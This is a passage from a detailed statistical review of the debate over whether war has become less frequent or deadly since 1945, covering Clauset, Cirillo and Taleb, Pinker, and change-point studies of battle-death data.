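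Clauset takes this position in his chapter on Richardson, where he writes that a change is possible but cannot have been dramatic. He estimates that the lull would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. In Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, he goes further and says that nuclear weapons have evidently not changed how often wars begin or how their sizes are distributed. His test can't support a claim that strong, because nuclear weapons could have halved the risk of a large war without the test detecting it.

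The record is even less informative about wars on the scale of the Second World War. Clauset's best fit puts the chance of such a war at about 0.46% a year, and at that rate the probability of going 80 years without one is 69%. The absence of a third world war is therefore very weak evidence either way about whether the risk has fallen.

A stable world total could also hide changes that offset each other. Clauset suggests that war became rarer among European powers after 1945 while conflicts became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. He restricts his data to battle deaths in interstate wars because historians have measured these most consistently, so his result doesn't cover civil wars or civilian deaths. His result is also compatible with Pinker's claim that an individual's risk of dying in war has fallen, because world population grew while the absolute number and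 size of wars stayed roughly level. Studies that search for a change point in the severity of wars challenge the stationary view more directly.

### The chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War

If the process is stationary, the best fit gives a 0.46% chance per year of a war as deadly as the Second World War. That means one such war every 217 years on average, and the 37% chance per century calculated earlier. Clauset's own figures are higher, at 43% per century and one such war every 161 years, because he averages over models fitted to many resamples of the 95 wars. Averaging raises the forecast because lowering the exponent increases the chance of such a war more than raising it by the same amount reduces it. The best-fit exponent of 0.53 gives 37% per century, while exponents one standard error lower and higher, at 0.46 and 0.60, give 55% and 23%, which average 39%.

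Uncertainty about the exponent thus accounts for about a third of the difference between 37% and 43%. The rest probably comes from the threshold and the number of wars above it, which can also vary between resamples. Averaging in this way is reasonable for someone who wants a single probability and doesn't know the true exponent. But it tends to give a higher probability when the record is shorter or less reliable, even if the best estimate of the exponent is the same.

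Clauset also estimated the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths. The median is 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of less than 400 years and a 5% chance of more than 11,000. The simple formula gives a median of about 1,320 years. Clauset uses his estimate as an argument rather than a prediction. He reasons that the present statistical pattern of wars can't extend far back into history, because no such war occurred. The argument is weak, since fewer than a billion people were alive before about 1800, which made a war of that size impossible whatever the pattern.

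### Escalation as a mechanism

If one process produces both minor and catastrophic wars, something must make a few of them grow enormously. Braumoeller told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that his field studies how wars start, not how they escalate. The 2025 study by Clauset, Cederman and colleagues examines escalation. A war can become large by starting with heavy fighting, by lasting a long time or by intensifying. Duration alone is a poor guide to a war's size. By 2008 the Ethiopian government had fought the Oromo Liberation Front for 25 years with about 650 deaths, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in battle between 1946 and 1949.

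In their model, the deaths in one year are the deaths in the previous year multiplied by a random escalation factor λ:

x_{t+1} = λ·x_t.

If a war kills 2,000 people in its first year, a factor of 5 raises the toll to 10,000 in the second year, and a factor of 0.5 lowers it to 5,000 in the third, for a total of 17,000. The Guatemalan civil war followed a similar pattern, with about 2,000 deaths in most years and a jump to 10,000 in the early 1980s.

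PRIO's yearly estimates of battle deaths for 1946 to 2008 give 1,415 values of the factor λ from 188 civil wars and 97 from 18 interstate wars. For civil wars, 44% of the factors equal 1, probably because PRIO often had only a total for several years and divided it evenly. The remaining factors follow a power law in both directions, so a tenfold increase is about as likely as a tenfold decrease. The density exponent is 2.1, with a standard error of 0.1, which corresponds to a = 1.1. Each additional year of war carries about a 10% risk that the fighting roughly doubles and a 1% risk that it grows tenfold or more.

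Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to become less intense the following year. The researchers see no such tendency in large interstate wars, and suggest that states can keep escalating because they can tax, conscript and bring in allies. This contrast is central to their explanation of why interstate wars have the heavier tail, but they have only 97 factors for interstate wars.

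To test the model on civil wars, they drew each simulated war's duration, first-year death toll and escalation factors from the historical values, with the factors depending on how intense the war already was. The simulated death tolls closely matched the real ones at every size, although the model has no fitted parameters. When they removed escalation by setting λ to 1 in every year, the model produced too few civil wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, but about the right number of the very largest. The researchers consider the match for the largest wars misleading, because removing escalation also removed the tendency of large civil wars to calm down. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim in their summary that models without escalation fail to produce large enough conflicts.

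That statement holds for interstate wars. Multiplying the toll of a one-year war by a randomly chosen duration gave too few large wars. PRIO's data include too few interstate wars to build a separate model, so the researchers adapted their civil war model. They multiplied the first-year toll by 20, used the shorter durations of interstate wars and removed the tendency to deescalate. The adapted model nearly matched the sizes of the 95 wars since 1823 but produced somewhat too few of the largest. A version with stronger escalation fitted better.

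The better fit may be largely due to how they strengthened escalation. The main text describes two random factors for each year, whereas the appendix describes one factor multiplied by itself. Squaring a quantity halves its tail exponent, so a = 1.1 becomes a = 0.55, almost the same as Clauset's 0.53 for whole wars. Two independent factors would leave the exponent of the far tail at about 1.1. The simulations show that escalation can generate a tail as heavy as the real one, but other settings also fit well, and we can't yet tell from the data which is right.

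The model also assumes stationarity instead of testing it, since it applies escalation factors measured after 1946 to wars from as early as 1823. But it suggests how the statistics of war could stay the same while weapons, populations and the number of states changed so much, which Clauset had found hard to explain. If the odds that a war intensifies from one year to the next have stayed roughly constant, the distribution of final sizes could be stable too.

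The researchers used the model for two forecasting exercises, both on civil wars. In the first, they imagined a civil war starting in 2025 or 2060 in the United States, China, India or Nigeria. The most likely total was around 50,000 battle deaths for China and India and around 10,000 for the United States and Nigeria, but most of the probability in each case lay between 1,000 and 1,000,000. They attribute this range to escalation. But much of the range must come from the first year, because they calculated first-year deaths by multiplying each country's population by a death rate drawn from past civil wars, and those rates vary about a millionfold. For a country of 340 million people, they give a range from about 3 deaths to 3.4 million in the first year.

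The second exercise avoids that problem by starting from the known death tolls of wars under way in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar in 2008. The forecasts are again very wide. All three wars had lasted more than four years, and in the historical data a civil war that old has about a 9% chance of ending in any given year. Under the model, each war would therefore continue for about another decade on average and could escalate in any year.

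## The view that the record understates the true average

Clauset's results suggest that the quiet decades since 1945 are weak evidence that the risk of great wars has fallen. Cirillo and Taleb agree, and add that the average death toll in the historical record understates the true average, because the record is too short to contain the wars that contribute most to it.

Suppose that 999 wars in 1,000 kill 10,000 people each and the remaining one kills a billion. The true average is about a million. A historian with records of 100 wars has a 90% chance of having none of the huge ones and calculating an average of 10,000. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, call this a small-sample bias. The sample average is technically unbiased, because the other 10% of historians would find an average of 10 million or more, and the errors would cancel out over many repeated histories.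 But we have only one history, and the average calculated from it is probably too low.

### Raw and rescaled death tolls

The dataset covers 565 conflicts, from Boudicca's revolt against Rome in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State, which was still going on in 2015. Each killed more than 3,000 people, counting soldiers and civilians. It also includes mass killing by a few dictatorships, such as Stalin's and Mao's, because Pinker and others had included it. The median toll is 40,000, and three quarters of the conflicts killed fewer than 182,000 people, but the average is about 1.07 million.

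Cirillo and Taleb analyse these tolls both raw and rescaled. They rescale a toll by multiplying the share of humanity that the conflict killed by 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015. This raises the Second World War's toll from 73 million to 228 million, and the An Lushan rebellion's from 13 million to 389 million. The largest rescaled toll is that of China's Three Kingdoms wars in the third century, which killed 38 million people, or 19% of humanity, equivalent to 1.35 billion in 2015. Pinker had rescaled tolls this way, and Cirillo and Taleb do so for comparison, although, like Clauset, they object that it can make war appear to decline.

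### From an infinite mean to a shadow mean

For rescaled tolls above 145,000, the generalized Pareto fit gives ξ = 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. The corresponding tail exponent a is 0.63, which means a slightly heavier tail than the 0.67 for raw tolls. Both exponents imply an infinite mean, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than the world's population. The recorded wars are too small to show where the curve bends down towards that limit.

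Cirillo and Taleb handle this by stretching the data so that the limit disappears, fitting the tail, and then reversing the stretch. They use the transformation

φ(Y) = L − H·log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where Y is the rescaled toll, L the threshold, H the upper limit of 7.2 billion and log the natural logarithm. It leaves L unchanged, barely moves tolls far below H, and sends H to infinity. The Second World War moves only from 228 to 231 million and the Three Kingdoms wars from 1.35 to 1.50 billion, but a war that killed 99% of humanity would move from 7.1 to 33 billion.

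The transformed tolls, which they call dual data, have no upper limit, so the standard tail model applies. The fit gives almost the same ξ as before (1.5915 instead of 1.5868) and a scale σ of about 497,000. Reversing the transformation gives the probability that a conflict above the threshold kills at least y people:

P(Y ≥ y) = (1 + ξ(φ(y) − L)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This probability falls to zero as y approaches H, so the mean is finite. With c = aσ/H, and Γ for the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard integral, the shadow mean is

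E[Y] = L + (H − L)·e^c·c^a·Γ(1 − a, c).

Cirillo and Taleb compare it with the ordinary sample mean at six thresholds, using rescaled tolls.

| Threshold | Shadow mean | Sample mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.8 million | 12.8 million | 2.88 |
| 100,000 | 36.8 million | 15.2 million | 2.43 |
| 145,000 | 36.9 million | 17.7 million | 2.08 |
| 300,000 | 44.1 million | 22.6 million | 1.95 |
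| 500,000 | 56.5 million | 28.8 million | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 65.5 million | 39.5 million | 1.66 |

They print the last ratio as 1.85, but the two means give 1.66. For raw tolls they report ratios from 1.6 to 7.5.

Cirillo and Taleb weakened their headline claim between versions. The abstract of the first version, quoted in the forum post *No peace in our time?*, put the true mean at probably at least three times the sample mean. The later preprint lowered this to at least 1.5 times, though Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) still has the higher figure. The preprint also says that the sample mean underestimates the true mean especially at low thresholds, whereas the abstract of the published article says that it does so at high ones.

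The pattern at low thresholds comes from refitting the curve. Conflicts that killed between 50,000 and 145,000 people add almost nothing to the average, so a single curve would give nearly the same ratio at both thresholds. Converted to a common threshold of 145,000, the six fits give shadow means of about 29 to 51 million. With the published parameters for that threshold, the formula gives 30.5 million, or 1.7 times the sample mean, which doesn't match the table either.

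The exponent ξ adds more uncertainty. With σ fixed, lowering ξ by two standard errors gives a shadow mean of about 15 million, and raising it by two gives about 55 million. The sample mean of 17.7 million lies inside that range. So the data favour a true mean above the sample mean, but they don't establish the preprint's claim that it is at least 1.5 times as large.

### What the shadow mean depends on

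Cirillo and Taleb found that varying H between 6 and 9 billion has little effect. At 9 billion the shadow mean rises from 36.9 to 40.4 million. This matches the formula, in which the mean grows roughly as H^(1−a), here H^0.37. But the world population is only an upper bound on a war's death toll, and the practical limit might be far lower. If no war could kill a larger share of humanity than the Three Kingdoms wars did, the formula with the same a and σ would give a shadow mean of about 16 million, slightly less than the sample mean.

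The result therefore depends mostly on wars larger than any in the record. On the published parameters, such wars contribute about 63% of the shadow mean. Wars that kill more than half of humanity contribute 45%, although only about one in 440 conflicts above the threshold is that large. The record has roughly 330 conflicts above the threshold, so it had about an even chance of containing no war that large. A sample average tends to be too low when such rare, large events are missing, but their absence also means that the record can't confirm that the curve extends that far.

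The estimated mean also depends on how the curve ends. An unlimited power law assigns some probability to impossible tolls above 7.2 billion, and reversing φ moves that probability to tolls between 4.6 and 7.2 billion. If the curve instead stopped at 7.2 billion, with the impossible tolls excluded, the mean would be about 21 million, or 1.2 times the sample mean. The war data give no reason to prefer either ending.

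Rescaling greatly increases the most extreme forecasts. In their symposium chapter, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that one conflict in 1,000 kills at least 801 million people using the raw data, and at least 4.75 billion using the rescaled data. Their list has about one conflict a year since 1500, so the rescaled estimate implies a war that kills two thirds of humanity about once every thousand years.

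Rescaling a war's death toll means assuming that the war would have killed the same share of a larger world. That is doubtful for the Three Kingdoms wars, which were fought inside China over about sixty years and account for nearly a quarter of all rescaled deaths above the threshold. The problem with raw tolls is that the method applies a limit of 7.2 billion deaths even to centuries when about 200 million people were alive.

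Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war involving the Romans could hardly have reached the Americas, whereas a modern war could spread everywhere and modern weapons could kill everyone. This gives reason to fear that the risk is higher now than in the past, but also to doubt that ancient and modern wars belong on one curve. They say they don't assume a single process behind all conflicts, but forecasting from their fit still requires at least that the overall mix of severities stay the same.

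### How long the world waits for a great war

For the second part of their case, Cirillo and Taleb calculate the average time between conflicts above several size thresholds, and how far the gaps typically differ from that average (the mean absolute deviation).

| Minimum deaths | Average gap, raw tolls | Typical departure | Average gap, rescaled tolls | Typical departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 24 years | 35 years | 10 years | 16 years |
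| 5 million | 93 years | 114 years | 35 years | 47 years |
| 50 million | 346 years | 326 years | 104 years | 114 years |

They conclude that sixty years without a conflict that kills more than 5 million people is far too short a time to show a decline. If such conflicts arrived at a constant rate, the chance of sixty years without one would be 52% using the raw average gap between them and 18% using the rescaled average gap.

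But the table is evidence against a constant rate over the whole period. If the rate were constant, gaps would typically differ from the average gap by about 0.74 times its length. The figure is 1.2 times for raw tolls of 5 million and 1.5 times for 500,000. The most likely reasons are that many early conflicts are missing from the record and that smaller populations had fewer wars with millions of deaths. Either reason would mean that the recent rate is higher than the 2,000-year average, so the probability of a sixty-year quiet spell is below 52%.

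Cirillo and Taleb avoid the worst of this problem in their formal test, which covers only the 504 conflicts since 1500. They find that the gaps between large conflicts roughly follow the exponential curve that a constant rate produces, and that the length of one gap doesn't help predict the next. They also can't reject the hypothesis that equal periods have equal expected numbers of conflicts. This result is hard to reconcile with a chart in their symposium chapter, where the number of conflicts per twenty years clearly rises between 1500 and 2015. They suggest that better reporting may explain the rise.

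### The exchange with Pinker

The dispute with Pinker began before these papers. ProSocial World's *Steven Pinker and his critics* (2012) describes how Taleb posted a draft essay calling the long peace a statistical illusion, and Pinker replied on his own website.

In the later symposium chapter, Cirillo and Taleb accuse Pinker of explaining why violence fell before establishing that it had. They compare him with the historian H. T. Buckle, who in 1858 asked how much moral feelings had contributed to nearly forty years of peace. They also argue that Pinker's case depends on doubtful data. He uses the highest estimate for the An Lushan rebellion and counts the Mongol invasions as one event, although historians list between 12 and 55 separate conflicts.

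In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, Taleb uses simulation to test the apparent fall in conflict death tolls since 1945. He fits a straight line to the rescaled tolls of about 206 successive conflicts, starting with the Second World War, which gives a fall of about 156,000 deaths per conflict. He then generates 100,000 artificial histories that start with the same war and continue with random draws from an unchanging heavy tail. The slopes in these histories have a standard deviation of about 404,000, so the real slope is about 0.3 standard deviations from their average, and Taleb concludes that the fall is noise.

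This test could not have detected a decline, however large. If every conflict after the Second World War had killed nobody, the line would have sloped down by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, less than the slope Taleb dismisses. The slope of a straight line fitted to such uneven data depends mostly on where the few largest tolls fall in the sequence.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replies that Taleb attacks claims the book doesn't make. He says he never claimed that the mean of war deaths had changed, and that the book warns that power laws lack calculable means. By "the long peace" he means only that wars between great powers and between developed states have fallen essentially to zero since 1945. He calls this a fact about the past and says it doesn't rule out a major war in the future.

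Pinker argues that luck is an unlikely explanation for the relative peace since 1945. Conscription, length of military service and military spending relative to GDP have all fallen since then, and territorial conquest has nearly disappeared. He adds that scholars noted many of these changes more than three decades before he wrote, so nobody came up with them afterwards to explain a lucky run. He also says the chance of war may have fallen while the worst possible war has become more destructive, in which case the question of whether the world is "safer" overall has no clear answer.

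Cirillo and Taleb reject that separation in their chapter. Since the largest events determine almost the whole mean, they argue, nobody can say that violence has dropped while leaving open whether the risk of extreme events has. They are right about expected deaths, which would rise if wars became half as frequent but the largest became ten times as deadly. But their argument doesn't address Pinker's narrower claim about how often certain states fight each other. A count of wars gives a war with 70 million deaths the same weight as one with 10,000, so heavy-tailed severity doesn't make the count unreliable. A decline in great-power wars is hard to establish because they were rare to begin with.

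Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, accepts that the risk of war may not have changed, but objects that Cirillo and Taleb fit a model without a trend, fail to reject it, and then treat this as proof that there is no trend. He imagines a coin that gives 250 heads in 500 tosses and, after being damaged, 35 heads in the next 50. A standard test on all 550 tosses does not reject a fair coin, because the first 500 outweigh the last 50, but a test on the last 50 alone does. In the same way, a test on two thousand years of conflicts can miss a change in the last seventy years.

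Spagat also complains that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data, so others couldn't check the entries. For *Statistics of War Casualties* (2019), a bachelor's thesis that Cirillo supervised, Mokhov collected data on wars from 768 to 2019 and again found signs of a long right tail. This supports the general shape of the distribution, but doesn't settle whether wars since 1945 follow the same curve as earlier ones, which requires comparing the two periods directly.

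## The view that war became less deadly after 1945

Pinker measures violence mainly by the risk to one person. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he argues that an individual's chance of dying by violence has fallen greatly over the centuries. As *After the Hemoclysm* (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel) points out, his case about war is narrower. It concentrates on the long peace and the years after the Cold War, which he calls the "new peace". He describes rises and falls in war in Europe since 1400, with no steady decline.

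His thesis makes three separate claims about war: great powers have stopped fighting each other, wars kill fewer people than they used to, and the average person is less likely to die in one. If r is the number of wars per year, E[X] their average death toll and N the world population, a person's yearly risk is

r·E[X]/N.

Population growth alone would have cut this risk by almost two thirds between 1950 and 2010, as the number of people rose from about 2.5 billion to 6.9 billion. Great-power wars could also disappear while civil wars became more common or deadlier.

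The most direct evidence is for a fall in each person's risk of dying in battle. In *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006) revised the figures for 1900 to 2002 and found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. An earlier study had found a roughly constant risk since 1816, which they attribute to irregularities in the Correlates of War death tolls. But a series that starts in 1900 has both world wars in its first half, so almost any later period looks safe by comparison. To distinguish a real change from luck, researchers have to test whether the wars of the two periods could have come from the same distribution.

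### A change point in 1965 or 1950

In a University of Oslo blog post, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort reanalysed the 95 interstate wars behind Clauset's finding that the statistics of war had not changed. He took the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and let the tail exponent change once, at an unknown date. The contrast between earlier and later wars was sharpest when he split them at 7 February 1965, the start of the main phase of the Vietnam War. The exponent was 0.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 0.93 for the 14 later ones. With those exponents, the chance that a war above the threshold kills at least a million soldiers falls from 11% to 1%.

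Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for this difference, but he seems to have swapped the sizes of the two groups. With the sizes switched back, the same test gives about 0.017. Even that overstates the evidence, because the test treats 1965 as a date chosen in advance, when it was selected for having the sharpest contrast. Hjort also ran two tests that allow for an unknown date. One found no significant change, and the other, which he had tuned to detect a single break, gave a p-value of 0.06. His colleague Céline Cunen, who ran the search for the date, warned in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* that the result was not conclusive.

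If the break is real, forecasts should be much lower. The estimated chance per century of another war as deadly as the Second World War is about 3% using only the wars since 1965, compared with 37% using the whole record. But the 3% depends on an exponent estimated from 14 wars, which has a standard error of about 0.25. Moving the exponent two standard errors either way gives chances from 0.06% to 72%.

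The exponent can also stay the same while large wars become rarer, so Braumoeller's comparison of slopes could miss such a decline. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) therefore modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths across all 95 wars, while accounting for the power law among the largest.

Hjort's blog post has a simple example of a curve for the whole distribution. He lets the logarithm of the death toll follow a gamma distribution, a flexible skewed curve with a shape k and a rate b. For large x, the chance of a toll above x then falls approximately in proportion to

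(ln x)^(k−1) · x^(−b).

This curve is close to a power law with a = b, because ln x changes slowly, but it can bend to fit the data on smaller wars. Fitted separately to the wars before and after 1945, it gives a median death toll of 11,808 for the earlier wars and 5,330 for the later ones.

In the published analysis, the most likely change point is 1950. The upper quartile, the toll that a quarter of wars reach, falls by 76%, from 63,545 battle deaths to 14,943. In slides for a talk, Hjort reports a p-value of 0.022 for a change in the upper quartile and no significant change in the median. This suggests that there have been fewer large wars, but the typical war may be about as deadly as before.

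Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after the Korean War had killed "a quarter as many people" as earlier ones. His figure matches the fall in the upper quartile but doesn't describe total deaths, which depend mostly on the two world wars. The 95% interval for the date of the break is very wide, and Hjort told the magazine that the break could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Cunen nevertheless said that researchers can already call the world more peaceful. That is a reasonable reading for large wars, but a war at the upper quartile, before or after the break, is hundreds of times smaller than the Second World War, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of another war on that scale.

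### A search for several change points

A method that allows only one change can't detect a violent period with calmer ones on both sides. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed any number. They put the wars in order of their starting dates and cut the series into segments at m change points, choosing the cuts that minimise

C₁ + C₂ + … + C_{m+1} + f(m).

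Each C measures how badly a single distribution describes one segment. The penalty f(m) grows with the number of cuts, so an extra cut is added only if it improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. Many standard methods compare means or variances, which are unreliable when tails are heavy. Fagan and colleagues instead compare the observed distributions of the segments, giving extra weight to the largest values.

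They first tried the available methods on artificial series of 600 events in which a increased from 1.05 to 1.55 halfway through. Most methods failed, and one reported at least 50 changes where there was only one. Two versions of their preferred method did much better. The typical error in locating the change was about 16 events with a penalty called CROPS and about 50 with one called mBIC.

Both versions also found changes in series that had none. In these trials, mBIC found at least one change about 45% of the time, and CROPS found three or more about 64% of the time. Fagan and colleagues therefore trust a date only when both versions find it.

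They applied this rule to all the wars in Correlates of War, including civil and colonial wars, and to a list by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch that adds wars missing from Correlates of War. They analysed both lists twice, once using absolute deaths and once using deaths as a share of world population.

| Data | Absolute battle deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | 1913 and 1946, both found with confidence | similar dates, plus 1883 and 1994, with less confidence |
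| Gleditsch's list | several candidates, but the two versions disagree | 1994 found with confidence, other dates uncertain |

The candidates in Gleditsch's list also include the 1840s and the mid-1930s. Across subsets of the data, the change around 1994 recurs most consistently, followed by one in the 1830s, while the dates between 1910 and 1950 vary more. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, the 2019 preprint, claimed changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994 regardless of how the data were presented. In the published abstract, the claim covers only broad periods, such as the early to mid-20th century.

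Two further checks support the method. It detected no change among wars between non-state groups, so it doesn't detect a change in every real dataset. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation, which allows for the upper limit on death tolls, made little difference to the results in most cases, though it moved the first change in the combined Correlates of War data from 1913 to 1936.

Fagan and colleagues estimate when the distribution changed but not by how much. They interpret the dates around the world wars as the start and end of a "great violence". Their method compares each segment only with its neighbours, so these dates don't show that wars after 1946 were less deadly than wars before 1913. Clauset's counts of large interstate wars suggest that the later wars may not have been less deadly. The University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020)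 describes the change in the 1990s as a move towards peace, but the lists of wars end in 2007, only 13 years after 1994.

### Battle deaths as a share of world population

Spagat and van Weezel tested only two dates for a break, 1945 and 1950. According to Spagat and colleagues, the two found a downward shift in the size of wars from 1950, but only when they measured size as battle deaths per 100,000 of world population. For each size, they calculated how likely it was that so few wars after the break would reach it if the share doing so had stayed the same as before. No size gave a p-value below 0.05 with the break at 1945, but many did with the break at 1950, and some of those p-values were below 0.01.

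The date matters so much because two of the largest wars, the Chinese civil war and the Korean War, began between 1945 and 1950. Moving the break to 1950 puts all eight of the largest wars by share of population killed in the earlier period. About a third of the roughly 570 wars in Gleditsch's list began after 1950, so if nothing had changed, there would be about a 4% chance of all eight falling in the earlier period. As with 1945, the strength of this evidence depends on whether there was an independent reason to choose the date. With either date, there is little evidence that the very largest wars became rarer. If one war in 362 is as large as the Second World War, there is a 56% chance that none of the next 212 will be.

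van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, estimated the probability of a decline directly, using Gleditsch's list for 1816 to 2007. Suppose that before some date a wars reached a given size and b did not (here a is a count, not the tail exponent), and that afterwards y out of n wars reached it. He describes the share of wars that reach this size by a Beta(a, b) distribution before the later wars are added, and by Beta(a + y, b + n − y) afterwards. The probability of a decline is then how often a random draw from the second distribution is lower than one from the first. He repeats this for several sizes and many possible dates.

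Following guidance for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, Van Weezel uses a probability of 0.66 as the threshold for calling a decline likely. When war size is measured by deaths as a share of population, the probability of a decline, averaged across sizes, first passes 0.66 with a break at 1940. It stays above that level for all later dates and is highest at 1947. For most sizes, the share of wars after 1947 that reached that size was about half the share predicted from earlier wars. The exception is around 32 deaths per 100,000 people, where the share matches the prediction.

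His method understates how clearly the two periods differ, because the second distribution also includes the earlier wars. If 36 of 360 earlier wars and 10 of 200 later wars reached some size, his method would give about an 82% probability of a decline, while comparing the two periods directly would give about 99%. But population growth could explain most of the halving. World population was roughly three times as large in the later period, so a war had to kill roughly three times as many people to reach the same share of the population. With a tail exponent of 0.53, that alone would reduce the fraction of wars reaching a given size by a factor of about 1.8.

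With absolute deaths, the probability of a decline never exceeds 0.37. That figure is slightly too low because the average includes the category of wars with at least 1,000 deaths, which covers every war on the list and so necessarily has a zero probability of decline. Leaving that category out would raise the peak to about 0.42, so no decline would still be more likely. Van Weezel concludes that the absolute numbers give no convincing evidence that wars became less severe, and none that they became more severe.

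### Evidence from a wider list of wars

Spagat and colleagues argue that Correlates of War's list of interstate wars makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. For years before 1920, the list includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. Their 2023 working paper instead uses Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that doesn't require the sides to be states. A war is conventional in this list if organised armies fight directly and at least 500 people die in battle.

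| Soldiers killed in the war | Wars per year, 1800–1950 | Wars per year, 1951–2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number on the list | 1.34 | 0.80 | −40% |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 0.65 | 0.46 | −29% |
| More than 100,000 | 0.066 | 0.066 | none |

If wars still started at the old rate, the chance of seeing so few after 1950 would be less than 1 in 10,000. For wars with above-median death tolls, the chance would be about 3%. This is the strongest evidence for a real change, because it requires neither a fitted tail nor an adjustment for population. In a Bayesian version, Spagat and colleagues put the probability of a fall at 0.91, or at 0.79 when they use only 1900 to 1950 as the baseline.

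The last row of the table is more important for estimating the risk of catastrophe, but it is based on only 14 wars: three before 1900, seven between 1900 and 1950, and four afterwards. The rate since 1950 is about half that of the previous fifty years and about twice that of the nineteenth century. Fourteen wars are too few to rule out a real decline. Even for wars above the median toll, the method used by Spagat and colleagues has less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall.

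Wars after 1950 killed almost 1.5 times as many soldiers per year as wars in the nineteenth century, but less than half as many per head of world population. Pinker's claim about personal risk therefore holds even against the nineteenth century, but the claim that wars kill fewer people depends on including the world wars in the comparison.

### Why war might have declined

According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, Pinker attributes the decline of violence to the modern state, commerce and cosmopolitanism, which in his view favoured empathy, self-control, morality and reason over predation, dominance and revenge. Other writers give more weight to nuclear deterrence, the idea that leaders avoid wars that could destroy their own countries. The political scientist John Mueller thinks people have gradually stopped seeing war as a sensible way to settle disputes. The Oslo researchers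 examined trade and democracy, both measured in the year before each war began. Their idea, Cunen told Apollon, is that a country that trades more with others is less likely to go to war.

Spagat and colleagues suggest that the Korean War could explain a change around 1950. North Korea tried to conquer the South, then the United States and its allies tried to conquer the North, and both attempts ended in disaster. Drawing on Cold War historians, Spagat and colleagues argue that leaders learned from this to manage their rivalry and keep wars limited. They credit the end of colonial wars, United Nations peacekeeping and the end of the Cold War with later reductions.

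The statistics can't distinguish between these causes. The estimated dates are too uncertain to separate the Korean War from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 or the founding of the United Nations in 1945. Trade, democracy and changing norms would probably have gradual effects, while the change-point methods are designed to detect sudden breaks. Fagan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test for gradual change.

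The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that part of the decline comes from better military medicine, because soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them. Better medicine can also keep a war out of the record by holding its battle deaths below 1,000. Spagat and colleagues accept that medicine had this effect, at least in richer countries, but count the saved lives as part of the decline. They add that leaving out deaths from disease hides a further improvement, since disease killed more American soldiers than combat did in every war before the Second World War. Their reply is sound if the question is how many people die, but Fazal's point matters more if it is whether states have become less willing to fight, because medicine can lower the death toll without changing that willingness.

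In a 2025 review of the research, Fazal concludes that great-power war has declined but that war in general has not necessarily declined. Nuclear deterrence would explain this pattern better than trade or changing norms, because it gives nuclear powers a strong reason not to fight each other but does much less to prevent civil wars or wars between smaller states.

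## What decides the dispute over the decline of war

Researchers on both sides mostly analyse the same wars, and Clauset and the Oslo statisticians reach opposite conclusions from the same 95. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) changed four of Clauset's choices to see which ones mattered. Dividing deaths by world population mattered most, and without it they found no sign of a decline. Moving the break from 1945 to 1950 strengthened the evidence of a decline, as did adding civil wars, probably because that made the sample larger. Replacing Correlates of War with Gleditsch's list made no difference.

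That last result may be misleading, since Gleditsch built his list from Correlates of War. Spagat and colleagues later found that one of the trends reverses in Project Mars, which doesn't require the sides to be recognised states. In Correlates of War, interstate wars began about half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950, whereas in Project Mars, conventional wars began nearly twice as often in the earlier period.

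### Deaths or deaths per head

A hypothetical world fights the same 13 wars every fifty years. One kills 2 million soldiers, four kill 400,000 each and eight kill 50,000 each. The population doubles from each period to the next.

| Period | World population | Soldiers killed | Killed per 100,000 people | Wars that kill at least 300,000 | Wars that kill at least 30 per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
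| 1 | 1 billion | 4 million | 400 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 billion | 4 million | 200 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 billion | 4 million | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 billion | 4 million | 50 | 5 | 0 |

The absolute number of war deaths has not changed, and we should expect another 4 million over the next fifty years. But the average person's risk of dying in a war has fallen by seven eighths, and the wars that killed the largest shares of the population have disappeared.

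Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes violence grows in proportion to it. On that assumption, a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. He objects similarly to dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight. Ten times as many states make about a hundred times as many pairs, so even if the number of wars stayed constant, the rate per pair would fall about a hundredfold.

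The usual reply is that a person's risk of dying in war matters regardless of what causes wars. Spagat and colleagues compare war with homicide. In 2018 India had less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's murder rate but more than 12 times as many murders, and both facts are useful. Spagat and van Weezel say that their results don't refute Clauset's, because the distribution of deaths per head can change while the distribution of absolute deaths stays the same.

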